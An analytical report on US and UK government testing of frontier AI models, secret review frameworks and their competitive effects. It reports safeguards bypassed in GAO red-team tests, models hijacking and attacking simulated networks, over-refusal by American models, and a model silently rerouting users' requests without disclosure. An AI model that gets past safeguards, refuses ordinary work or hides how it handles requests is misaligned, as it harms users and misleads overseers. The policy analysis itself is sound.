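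Yet Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with three times for Mythos in April. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate from under 1 to about 45 per cent, so it doesn't show that Kimi K3 had caught up with the April version of Mythos, which also completed more steps on average. But UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access. UK AISI had concluded the same about Mythos, and US officials had called a model with that ability a breakthrough three months before the Kimi K3 assessment.

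The comparison with American models also doesn't measure how much help users can get from each model. The testers turned off the American models' outer safeguards, such as filters, which are on for customers. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from developing exploits or attacking the simulated network. A criminal might therefore get more help from a weaker Chinese model than from a stronger American one that refuses the request.

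Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser before users had received the updates. Each attack cost about $1,000. Epoch considered the model 6 to 7 months behind.

The Kimi K3 report covers only cyber skills, and its overall cyber score comes from a single benchmark, so it can't show how far behind Kimi K3 was in general. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the model's general lag may be much shorter than its lag in cyber skills. One possible explanation is that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on the answers of Claude Fable 5, as White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had alleged. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have taught Kimi K3 a lot about programming and little about hacking. The cyber tests can't confirm Kratsios's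 accusation, however.

### Which policies have used the reports

The reports have influenced the debate in Congress. A letter about CAISI published by the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites the DeepSeek V4 evaluation alongside Trump's June executive order. In an August letter, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited the Kimi K3 findings and asked Lutnick how he would handle the risks of Chinese models and why CAISI had stopped publishing results on censorship. Khanna wrote that China may be only 3 to 6 months behind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had given the same range in April, about two weeks before CAISI published its estimate of eight months.

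Neither letter restricts a model, and in August the government was still considering what to do about Chinese models. Just Security proposes using a Commerce Department programme that can ban foreign technology from American networks. The department used it in 2024 to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, because Russian law could force the company to help Russian intelligence services. A ban on Moonshot for similar reasons wouldn't need a capability evaluation. The department could instead follow its 2025 rule on Chinese connected cars, which covers a whole category of technology. CAISI's tests could then help it decide which models and uses to restrict.

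Such a rule would need up-to-date tests. Just Security says no Chinese model would come close to meeting a good security standard, but in July 2026 none of the known public attacks that CAISI tried succeeded in hijacking GLM-5.2. Ten months earlier, CAISI had found DeepSeek's models very easy to hijack, so a rule based on the 2025 results would get GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking wrong. A rule based only on the new hijacking test would miss that GLM-5.2 still helped with exploit development and answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

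## Which developers gain and which lose

When officials call one company's model dangerous, they also affect its competitors, whether or not the finding is right. The finding can get the model delayed or banned, advertise its power, raise costs that large companies bear more easily, or influence who gets to use the model early.

### How long a lead lasts

The best AI model usually doesn't stay the best for long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports how long each model led Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. GPT-4 led for about a year. After Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

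Suppose Alder, the invented model from earlier, is ready for release and would lead for 49 days before a new version of its rival Birch overtakes it. If a government review delays Alder's release by 30 days and the new Birch arrives on schedule, Alder leads for only 19 days, losing about 60 per cent of its lead (30/49).

The developer loses less if it can do other work during the review. If Birch has to wait just as long, the developer keeps its whole lead, but both companies start selling a month late.

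| Situation | Days in the lead |
|---|---|
| No review | 49 |
| Alder waits 30 days, Birch doesn't | 19 |
| Alder's review overlaps with 20 days of other preparation, and Birch doesn't wait | 39 |
| Both wait 30 days | 49 |

Many customers prefer a cheaper model or one they already know, so topping an index doesn't guarantee sales. But losing 30 days could be expensive for a company that sells the most capable model at a premium price.

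Under the White House's voluntary testing framework, developers may find it difficult to prepare for release while the government tests their models. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release, when little other preparation remains. Employees would also have limited access to the model during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes "employees" to mean the company's own staff. If so, a developer that uses its newest model to write code would lose some of that help during the review.

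How much Anthropic lost to the export controls in June and July 2026 depended partly on OpenAI's delay. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, dates the debut of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to 9 July. Because of the export controls, Fable 5 was on sale for only about 11 of the days in between. But officials had also asked OpenAI to limit its release. If OpenAI would otherwise have given GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, Fable 5 would have had 17 days without that competitor had the government not intervened with either company. On that assumption, the government shortened Anthropic's head start over OpenAI by about six days, although it also stopped sales of Fable 5 for 18 days.

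### When a restriction is good publicity

In 1999, US export rules for about 50 countries restricted sales of computers above a certain processing speed. Apple's new Power Mac G4 exceeded the limit. Apple made a television advertisement in which tanks surrounded the computer and a narrator said that the government had classified a personal computer as a weapon for the first time and that PCs with Intel's Pentium chips were harmless.

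Calling the G4 a weapon exaggerated its power. Ordinary computers were reaching the export limit because chips had improved, and the government raised the limit within months. But the restriction was real, and it came from officials who don't earn money when a computer sells, so Apple's boast was more believable than if the company had only praised its own product.

Apple could joke because it could still sell the G4 to Americans and to customers in most rich countries. Anthropic couldn't sell Fable 5 to anyone during the June shutdown. Its position was closer to Apple's in April, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called Mythos a "step function change". His praise did Anthropic no harm and may have drawn customers to the Claude models already on sale.

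### Costs and early access

A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs more, as the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in their 1983 article *Raising Rivals' Costs*. The competitors may have to raise their prices, and the company can then charge more too. Suppose a testing rule costs Alder's developer $2 per customer and its smaller rivals $10. If the rivals raise their prices by $6 and Alder's developer does the same without losing customers, it earns $4 more from each one.

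Small companies often suffer more because much of the cost of a safety review is fixed. A bill of $20 million for tests, secure computers and lawyers is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 40 per cent for one that earns $50 million. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, said in 2018 that a larger company "inherently just has the resources" to follow more internet rules, according to Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026).

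A rule that covers only the most capable models puts the leading developers at a disadvantage, because only they pay for the review. Government approval could offset that disadvantage if customers start to treat it as a mark of quality.

Officials can also influence who uses a model before its general release. The June executive order lets them help developers choose trusted partners. A software company on a developer's list of partners can use the model to fix its products weeks before a competitor can. The developer's sales may depend on the list too. If officials remove a large bank from Alder's list but leave it on Birch's, the bank may become Birch's customer.

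Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warns in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* that the government could use this role against companies "that have any sort of conflict with the administration". The White House might also get the final say over who gets early access, according to a CNBC report cited by the Greek news site Reporter.gr. Anthropic might then need official approval for its partners in Project Glasswing, and OpenAI for its partners in Daybreak, a similar programme. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve or reject releases and that companies still decide when and how widely to release their models.

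*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a foreign policy think tank, accepts that holding Mythos back temporarily may have been right. But it warns that if export controls and limited releases become permanent, they could concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies and take money and attention away from repairing vulnerable software. The danger to competition is greatest if restrictions last after other developers have caught up, because they then give the chosen partners an advantage without keeping the capability from attackers.

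### Who saw the framework

The White House finished its testing framework by 1 August 2026 and explained it to invited companies three days later, but decided not to publish it. Nolan lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those at the meeting, and Forlini adds Microsoft. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework.

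Some companies saw a draft even earlier. Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, cites a Politico report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed it in late July and submitted edits. Companies often comment on draft rules and may know about technical problems that officials have missed, but agencies usually publish important drafts so that everyone can comment. A small developer that never saw the draft couldn't object to a change that Google proposed.

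The evidence that officials shut out small companies is mixed. Semafor reported that the administration generally excluded smaller and open-source developers from its discussions, but Forlini's sources said "a variety of smaller companies" attended the August meeting. A White House official told Politico that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three that had edited the draft. These accounts could all be true if officials invited a few small companies and left out most others.

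The 28 organisations that asked President Trump in September to publish the framework ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to the free-market group Americans for Prosperity. In their letter, on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation, they warn of a loss of public trust. They also warn that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could disadvantage smaller and open-source developers and "enable regulatory capture", in which regulated companies come to shape the regulator's decisions for their own benefit.

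The secrecy may burden small companies more than the rules do. Axios' sources said that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, though it doesn't clearly define either condition. Many companies with less advanced models would probably fall outside it. But a growing company can't tell when its next model will qualify, while a competitor that attended the meeting can at least make an informed guess. Semafor also reports concern in the industry that companies may decline to take part because they know too little about the review.

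Leaving open-weight models out of the reviews could help or hurt the companies that make them. These companies avoid the 30-day wait, which should help them catch up with developers of closed models. But Nolan reports a worry that customers will prefer closed models because they look "government-approved". A hospital that knows little about AI might take an official review as proof that a model is safe, and reject a less dangerous open model that had no way to get reviewed.

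The biggest companies still have regular access to officials. In December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, members of the president's AI task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss the accord on safety controls. The companies agreed on dates to start the audits and board reviews they had promised. The companies that signed the accord bear its costs, and smaller developers would face them only if customers, insurers or courts came to expect the same controls from everyone.

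Competition among the leaders still looks strong. In Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson cites near-weekly releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta as evidence of a healthy market. He is more worried about the suppliers of chips and power. The 17 changes of leader on Epoch's index support his view, but they are little evidence of how new companies will fare, since four large developers can compete fiercely even if a fifth can't afford to start.

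### Amazon's position

Amazon, whose chief executive told officials about the jailbreak, has invested in Anthropic but also competes with it by selling its own Nova models.

Suppose Amazon owned 15 per cent of Anthropic and the order reduced Anthropic's value by $10 billion. Amazon would lose $1.5 billion on its shares. To make up for that loss, its own AI business would have to gain more than $1.5 billion. But Amazon would have to compete with OpenAI, Google and others for the customers Anthropic lost. Amazon also sells Claude through its cloud service, so it could lose money when those customers left.

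Given these incentives, Amazon probably didn't plan to damage Anthropic, though they can't rule it out. Amazon may not have expected such a severe response, and a company doesn't always act in the interest of its whole business. Even if its motives were good, the episode gave officials a reason to be careful. A competitor may be the first to find a real flaw, and it may also gain the most if the government overreacts. Officials could deal with both possibilities by repeating the test themselves.

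### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic was growing fast before the order. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of about 80 times in the first quarter of 2026, according to a May report by the French technology site Clubic, which means they roughly tripled in three months (80^¼ ≈ 3). Reuters, citing a source, reported in August that annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

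The order didn't ruin Anthropic, but these figures don't show whether it helped or hurt. A company growing this fast can lose a lot of sales and still report a record month. Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days before the shutdown, so few businesses could have come to depend on it. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models, and publicity from the order might have attracted others. To separate these effects, someone would need to compare Anthropic's weekly sales with a good estimate of what it would have sold without the order.

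### Customers and Chinese models

Investors quickly decided that Chinese developers would gain. On 15 June, the first Monday after the order, shares in Zhipu, the company behind GLM-5.2, rose as much as 48 per cent and closed up about 33 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Zhipu shares jump* (2026). Five Democratic senators wrote in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff that shares in a Chinese lab under US trade restrictions roughly doubled after the order. The lab was probably Zhipu.

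The order can't explain all of that rise. JPMorgan and Bank of America had also become more optimistic about the company, though partly because of the order, and Zhipu released GLM-5.2 at around the same time. Its shares were already climbing steeply, too. The Next Web's *Zhipu weighs multibillion-dollar raise after 2,000% surge* describes a 21-fold rise in total, so if the shares doubled after 12 June, they had risen about tenfold before then. A share price also reflects what investors expect customers to do, and those expectations may be wrong.

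The South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* reports that developers and businesses around the world began to reconsider their dependence on American technology. Keeping a second supplier can make sense even if another shutdown is unlikely. For a company that would lose $10 million in a shutdown, a backup costing $200,000 a year is worthwhile if the chance of a shutdown is above 2 per cent a year.

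But Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that American companies were increasingly choosing Chinese models because they were cheaper and nearly as good. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino that the main attractions were cost and the freedom to adapt the models, though he thought the government's unpredictability made the problem worse. DoorDash, a food delivery company, planned to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and move routine analysis to cheaper Chinese models. A company worried mainly about American shutdowns would probably have moved its most important work first.

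Bresnick also pointed out that China might restrict foreign access to its most advanced models. An open-weight model that a company has already downloaded would keep working, but the company might not get the next version.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's network. According to the senators, the victim had to investigate the attack with a Chinese model because American models refused too many requests. This is the best-documented case of a customer choosing a Chinese model for a reason other than price. The models' safeguards caused the refusals, not the June order. The senators suspect that American developers are making their models too cautious because they can't tell what the government wants. Official pressure can have this effect, as Anthropic added a new filter to Fable 5 to get the export controls lifted, and the filter refuses more harmless requests. But nobody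 has shown that official pressure caused the refusals in this case.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, used the success of a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, to argue against regulation. Kimi K3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in blind tests of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) quotes his warning that America was "tying itself in knots" over data centres and the approval of new models, and that "this is how you lose the AI race."

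Kimi K3 shows that American developers have a strong competitor, so delays do them more harm. But its release isn't evidence that American rules created that competitor. Moonshot must have begun developing the model well before the June order, and the United States had no mandatory approval process that could have slowed its own companies. Sacks is more persuasive about the future, because the US government can delay American releases but not the release of an open-weight model in Beijing.

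### Do developers promote fear to win protection?

Sacks also accuses Anthropic of wanting regulation that would protect it from competitors. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), published on Freedom Bunker, a partisan site that strongly supports him, traces the accusation back to May 2025, when he said Anthropic took legitimate concerns and made "the most sensationalist version" of them. By October he was calling this a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". In August 2026 he used the phrase "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, to dismiss a proposed industry body that would test models before release.

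A queue for government review is a reasonable worry. If testers can review only one model at a time and each review takes 30 days, the last of three models submitted together will be ready after 90 days. But a queue of the most advanced models would hurt Anthropic and OpenAI first. It would protect them from smaller American companies only if those companies had to join it too, or if it was so expensive that those companies gave up trying to build advanced models.

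Others have made similar accusations. *Security expert* (Crilly, 2026) reports one specialist's view that Anthropic's warnings are hype, and describes how the company presents itself as the responsible alternative to OpenAI and xAI. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that large American developers are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models threaten their sales. Ferguson has also warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat", according to *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (Baker Botts, 2026).

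In a speech published by the FTC (2025), Ferguson cited the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Another economist, Bruce Yandle, added in 1983 that such rules often have two different groups of supporters, whom he called bootleggers and Baptists. Baptists in the American South wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from the ban because it closed legal shops for the day. Politicians could help the bootleggers while talking only about morality.

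A single company can both gain and lose. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the model's safeguards covered distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers. The Stimson Center explains that Anthropic passed such requests to a weaker model without telling the user, though it told users when it did this for other risky topics. After researchers complained, Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible on 11 June. Blocking distillation might keep dangerous skills from spreading, but it also stops competitors from copying an expensive product cheaply, and Anthropic could sincerely want both.

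The obvious reply to the accusation is that the government shut down Anthropic, the company that had warned so loudly about its own models. According to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Amodei published an essay on AI policy the day before the export controls. In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, Dean Ball compares Anthropic to an invented drug maker that has asked for stricter regulation for years and limits the sale of its own risky new drug. It then releases the drug without using a voluntary government review, some patients are hospitalized, and the government bans the drug indefinitely.

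The June order shows that Anthropic's warnings didn't protect it from the government, but it may still have hoped to win protective rules and failed. The rules it asked for are better evidence of its motives. Anthropic's proposal to let the government block models that fail safety tests would also tie penalties to global revenue, according to Axios. That would be an odd way to protect itself from small companies, since its own models would be among the first tested and its penalties among the largest.

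The proposal would protect Anthropic better against open-weight developers. They can't add a filter to every downloaded copy when someone discovers a new jailbreak, so they might find a safety test much harder to pass. This disadvantage could reflect a real difference in danger, and the rule would then be justified even though Anthropic gained from it. But if the test didn't measure marginal risk and blocked an open model that added nothing to what attackers could already do, Anthropic would gain and the rule wouldn't make anyone safer.

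Proposals to restrict Chinese models raise the same problem. According to Axios, the Commerce Department considered trade restrictions on several Chinese developers in 2025, and the NSA considered a public warning that would have discouraged American companies from using their models. In July 2026, Sacks said that treating Chinese open models as stolen property would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source development, according to ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He cited Thinking Machines and Cursor, two American companies that he said had built on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. A restriction aimed at Moonshot could hurt those companies too.

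Opponents of regulation also have money at stake. Sacks is an AI investor. Nvidia and Microsoft joined a coalition that opposes broad limits on open models, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*. Nvidia sells chips that run these models, and Microsoft rents out computers that can run them.

Programmable Mutter's *What the Anthropic fight says about AI regulation* argues that the usual debate over regulation misses how much freedom officials have when they use national security powers. Large companies can usually cope with published rules better than small ones because they can afford more lawyers and testers. When officials decide case by case, a company's relations with them may matter more than its size. In June 2026, Anthropic had to turn off its best model within hours, even though it was one of the richest AI companies in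 the world.

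## What would make an official assessment hard to inflate

An official assessment is hard to inflate if people outside the government can see how officials reached it and can get mistakes corrected. That requires officials to publish their thresholds, state how uncertain they are, and compare the model with others people can already use. The assessor should be independent of ministers and developers, outsiders should be able to repeat the tests, and the developer should have a right of appeal. By the end of 2026, some US publications met a few of these conditions, but the framework for testing new models met almost none.

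### Published thresholds

If officials choose a threshold after seeing the results, they can set it just below a model they want to restrict or just above one they want to release, however accurate the test is. Publishing the threshold before the test is run prevents this.

De Mooy (2026), an AI governance consultant, explains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that for decades the government published the limits that triggered export controls, such as key lengths for encryption and performance figures for computers, but kept its assessment methods classified. In 1999, Apple could compare the speed of its Power Mac G4 with the published limit. De Mooy wants the same for AI. The tests could stay secret, but developers should be able to predict, before they finish training a model, whether the government will want to review it.

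The comparison is imperfect because engineers choose the length of an encryption key, whereas testers have to measure a model's hacking skill, and the result depends on the tasks, the tools and the computing budget. A useful threshold would have to specify all three. For example, it might cover any model that takes over an undefended simulated company network in at least 30 per cent of attempts, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Officials could publish that rule without publishing their network, and a developer could build a similar network to roughly estimate whether its model would be covered.

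### The framework and the lawsuit

The White House has published no such rule. Its testing framework was ready by 1 August 2026, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that it was supposed to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity and the protection of intellectual property. The leaked definition of a covered model refers to undefined "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, so officials could include or exclude almost any leading closed model. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), officials from various parts of the administration will do the reviews, so it may be hard to tell who is responsible for a mistake.

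Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of government power, asked for the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records unless an exemption applies. It sued on 1 September. Writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) says it supports rigorous testing of frontier models but doesn't trust this administration to act in good faith without scrutiny.

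The government soon released 132 pages, but almost all of the text is illegible. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little from them except that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, took part in the discussions.

The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. On 30 October it sent Protect Democracy an index of 30 more records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index:

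| Records | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cyber security information, and privileged communications |
| Draft executive order, 24 May 2026 | 7 | Privileged communications |
| 28 emails and letters to AI companies about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

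The government says disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". The exemption it claims on that ground applies only to properly classified information. In August, The Next Web reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. If so, officials either classified the framework later or are relying on classified details in it. The law also requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt material. Officials say the seven-page document has no such part, even though they have already discussed it with several companies. They may be right about some of it, since companies, unlike the public, can promise to keep it secret. But as of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims.

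The index still shows that companies gave the Office of the National Cyber Director their confidential customer lists, and that officials wrote back to identify the partners "cleared" for early access. This fits Sam Altman's account of how the government handled GPT-5.6 in June. The first of these messages is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so officials were clearing partners before they had finished the rules. The government cited only the draft order of 24 May as the framework's legal authority, and it is withholding that order too.

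### Uncertainty and comparison

Stating how uncertain a result is helps guard against mistaking luck for skill. Suppose a model qualifies if it completes at least 3 of 10 attempts at a simulated attack. A model with a true success rate of 15 per cent would still qualify about 18 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of 30 per cent would fail to qualify about 38 per cent of the time. If the testers made 50 attempts and required at least 15 successes, the weaker model would qualify about 0.5 per cent of the time. A reader told only that a model "passed the threshold" can't tell whether the testers made 10 attempts or 50.

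CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of the White House's reviews or say whether a company took part. Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its new Astra model and that the process was "productive". Officials could say nothing if Astra did badly, or exaggerate its danger without showing a score if it did well.

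Comparing a new model with those people can already use guards against overstating its marginal risk. The leaked definition of a covered model includes only part of this comparison, because "state-of-the-art" means that a model is among the best but doesn't specify how much better it is than the others. Suppose the best open-weight model completes a simulated attack in 25 per cent of attempts and a new closed model does so in 30 per cent. The new model is state-of-the-art, but withholding it would deny attackers very little. Officials have excluded open models from the framework's reviews, but would still need to test them to make this comparison.

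Officials should also keep an older model in the comparison for several years, so that a series of small increases is visible. NIST's November draft on uplift may lead to standards for such comparisons, but it concerns methods and doesn't assess any model.

### Independence from ministers and developers

CAISI was never fully independent, but it lost much of its freedom in 2026. In April the White House asked its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after only a few days in the job. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's dispute with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. The White House also told CAISI to take down its May announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

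In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the executive order. Some of their colleagues believed Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. CAISI still published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July.

By November the centre, now called CAISSI, had no permanent head, and the director of NIST was acting in the role. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the centre had stopped publishing research. It also reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. NIST's draft on uplift shows that the centre could still publish guidance later that month,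 but the lack of new model assessments makes official claims hard to check.

White House control could distort the public's view of AI even if every published report were accurate. Suppose the centre tests 20 models and finds that 10 are dangerous. If the White House publishes 90 per cent of the reassuring reports and 30 per cent of the alarming ones, the public will see nine reassuring reports and three alarming ones, and will conclude that a quarter of the models are dangerous when half are. If the White House reverses those percentages, the public will think that three quarters are dangerous.

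The White House has reasons both to play down the centre's findings and to exaggerate them. It wants American companies to stay ahead of China and has mostly left them to police themselves, so it would not welcome a report that an American product is dangerous. Some critics told the Associated Press that the centre's findings could be "altered or muted" to suit the industry. But security officials who want a larger role in reviewing models gain from alarming findings. Even without instructions, a tester who expects the White House to bury a report on a popular American model may choose to test something else.

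One argument for moving the testers closer to the president is that it could bring them more attention and perhaps more money, as some people told the Associated Press. Even an independent centre will make plenty of honest mistakes if it can't afford good tests. But the White House could provide the money without deciding what the centre publishes. For example, the centre could announce each test when it starts and publish at least a short result by a fixed date, so that a missing report would be obvious.

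Independence from developers is a separate problem. OpenAI has called for CAISI to get more resources and responsibilities, and its global affairs chief praised the centre's testing. OpenAI may support CAISI because its testers are good, or because it prefers them to the security agencies, which might delay its products. Amodei and Altman have also promoted private evaluation firms, but their companies can limit what these firms see and stop using them. A firm that depends on a developer for access has a reason to understate what it finds.

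### Outside replication

A second team that repeats the assessment can catch mistakes the first team didn't notice, such as a faulty setup or a prompt that suits one model better than another. For example, GLM-5.2 scored higher in mathematics when CAISI changed the prompt. Replication also makes deliberate exaggeration riskier, because someone else may publish a different number.

The second team should choose some of its own tasks. If each team has an independent 10 per cent chance of making a serious error, both will do so only 1 per cent of the time. But if they use the same faulty tasks, they may well reach the same wrong answer. CAISI's work with UK AISI on Kimi K3 is a useful example because UK AISI answers to a different government and has its own tests. A joint report is still weaker evidence than two separate ones, since the teams can settle their differences before anyone else sees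 them.

Outsiders also need the full record of an agent's steps, as well as its final score. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. The booking may be correct even though the agent made a huge mistake along the way, which testers will notice only if they read the whole record. Similarly, they would need the record of a simulated attack to notice that an agent might have succeeded by exploiting an error in the test.

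None of this is possible for the White House's reviews. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected that the public can't judge "the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks" that companies have to meet. The government could let a few outside researchers with security clearances repeat the tests and publish whether they got the same results.

### A right of appeal

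An appeal can correct an error that earlier reviewers missed. De Mooy argues that officials should give a developer a written explanation of their evidence, reasoning and standard, with only narrow deletions for national security. She also argues that they should tell the developer how to get the restriction lifted, and that another government authority should hear the appeal. She points out that medicines, aviation and export control already have such procedures, although the exporter's rights were of limited use to Anthropic in June. The EU lets developers contest a designation, but the US executive order creates no right to do so.

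The appeal has to be quick. If a review lasts 30 days and an appeal takes six months, a developer will usually accept a wrong decision or change its product to satisfy the reviewers. A body that could rule within a week or two would be much more useful, even if it could consider only whether the evidence met the published threshold.

Appeals are also one-sided. A developer will challenge a finding that its model is dangerous, but it has no reason to challenge one that wrongly calls the model safe. If officials know that only their alarming findings will face an appeal, they may become too cautious about making them. Outside replication protects better against understatement because a second team can report a danger the first missed.

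### Three official texts compared

Three texts from 2026 differ widely in how much an outsider can check. One is a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, on whether chatbots would help with an attack, and another is CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The third is a statement on AI and cryptography, the mathematical methods that keep digital messages and payments secure. The Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued it on 2 December.

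| | GAO report on four chatbots | CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Joint statement on cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, but not which one did what | A named model | Unnamed discoveries about unnamed cryptography |
| Method | Describes the design but withholds the prompts | Names the benchmarks and explains the scoring | Reports a joint assessment with the companies involved |
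| Limits | Too few trials for statistical significance, and no comparison between chatbots | Gives a margin of error | Warns that capabilities are changing quickly |
| What outsiders can repeat | A similar test with their own prompts | The public benchmarks | Nothing |

The GAO's investigators covertly tested four chatbots in spring 2026. According to MeriTalk (2026), they randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. All four had safeguards that refused some requests, removed information or suspended accounts. The investigators got past the safeguards each time in less than 12 hours and used the answers to assemble plans that the GAO judged largely viable.

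The GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests were too few for statistical significance and covered only one point in time. If the four attempts were independent and equally difficult, four successes would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 40 per cent. The report is good evidence that the safeguards can fail, but it doesn't establish how often they fail.

The GAO's report also leaves the chatbots' marginal risk unclear, because the investigators used outside sources and their own experience as well as the chatbots' answers. Only an uplift study could have measured the chatbots' contribution. OpenAI asked the GAO to clarify where the details in the plans came from, and the GAO referred it to more information in the description of its methods. But the GAO did include the companies' replies, which gave them a modest form of appeal by letting readers see the disagreement.

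Careful wording didn't stop Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the report, from going further. She said the report showed that the threat was "no longer theoretical", and that without action by Congress it was a matter of when, not if, someone would use AI to carry out a major attack. Four tests can't support a prediction that confident, but because the GAO had stated its limits, anyone could compare her claim with the evidence.

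The joint statement on cryptography gives readers much less to compare. According to The Paypers (2026), the agencies confirmed that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies and companies concluded that these advances don't pose an "immediate and widespread threat" to it. That wording would still be accurate if the threat were immediate for only a few banks, or if it became widespread in a year. The agencies didn't say which systems were affected, so outsiders can't tell whether the danger is small or the wording only makes it seem small.

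The agencies may have had a good reason to withhold the names, since identifying a weak system before engineers have replaced it could help attackers. But they could have promised to publish the details by a certain date, or published a cryptographic hash of them, as Anthropic did for its software flaws in April. Outsiders could later have checked whether the reassurance was justified. The companies that made the discoveries also helped assess them, and they have an interest in how serious the public thinks the discoveries are. CAISI wasn't among the agencies that issued the statement.

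### Proposals for reform

In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed separating the people who set the standard from those who check models against it. Mingyan Liu, who wrote the proposal, reads the executive order as giving both jobs to the director of the NSA. If the NSA sets a poor standard, nobody outside it has the expertise and access to notice. She would have the Defense Department appoint as assessors some of its federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors check cloud services for government use.

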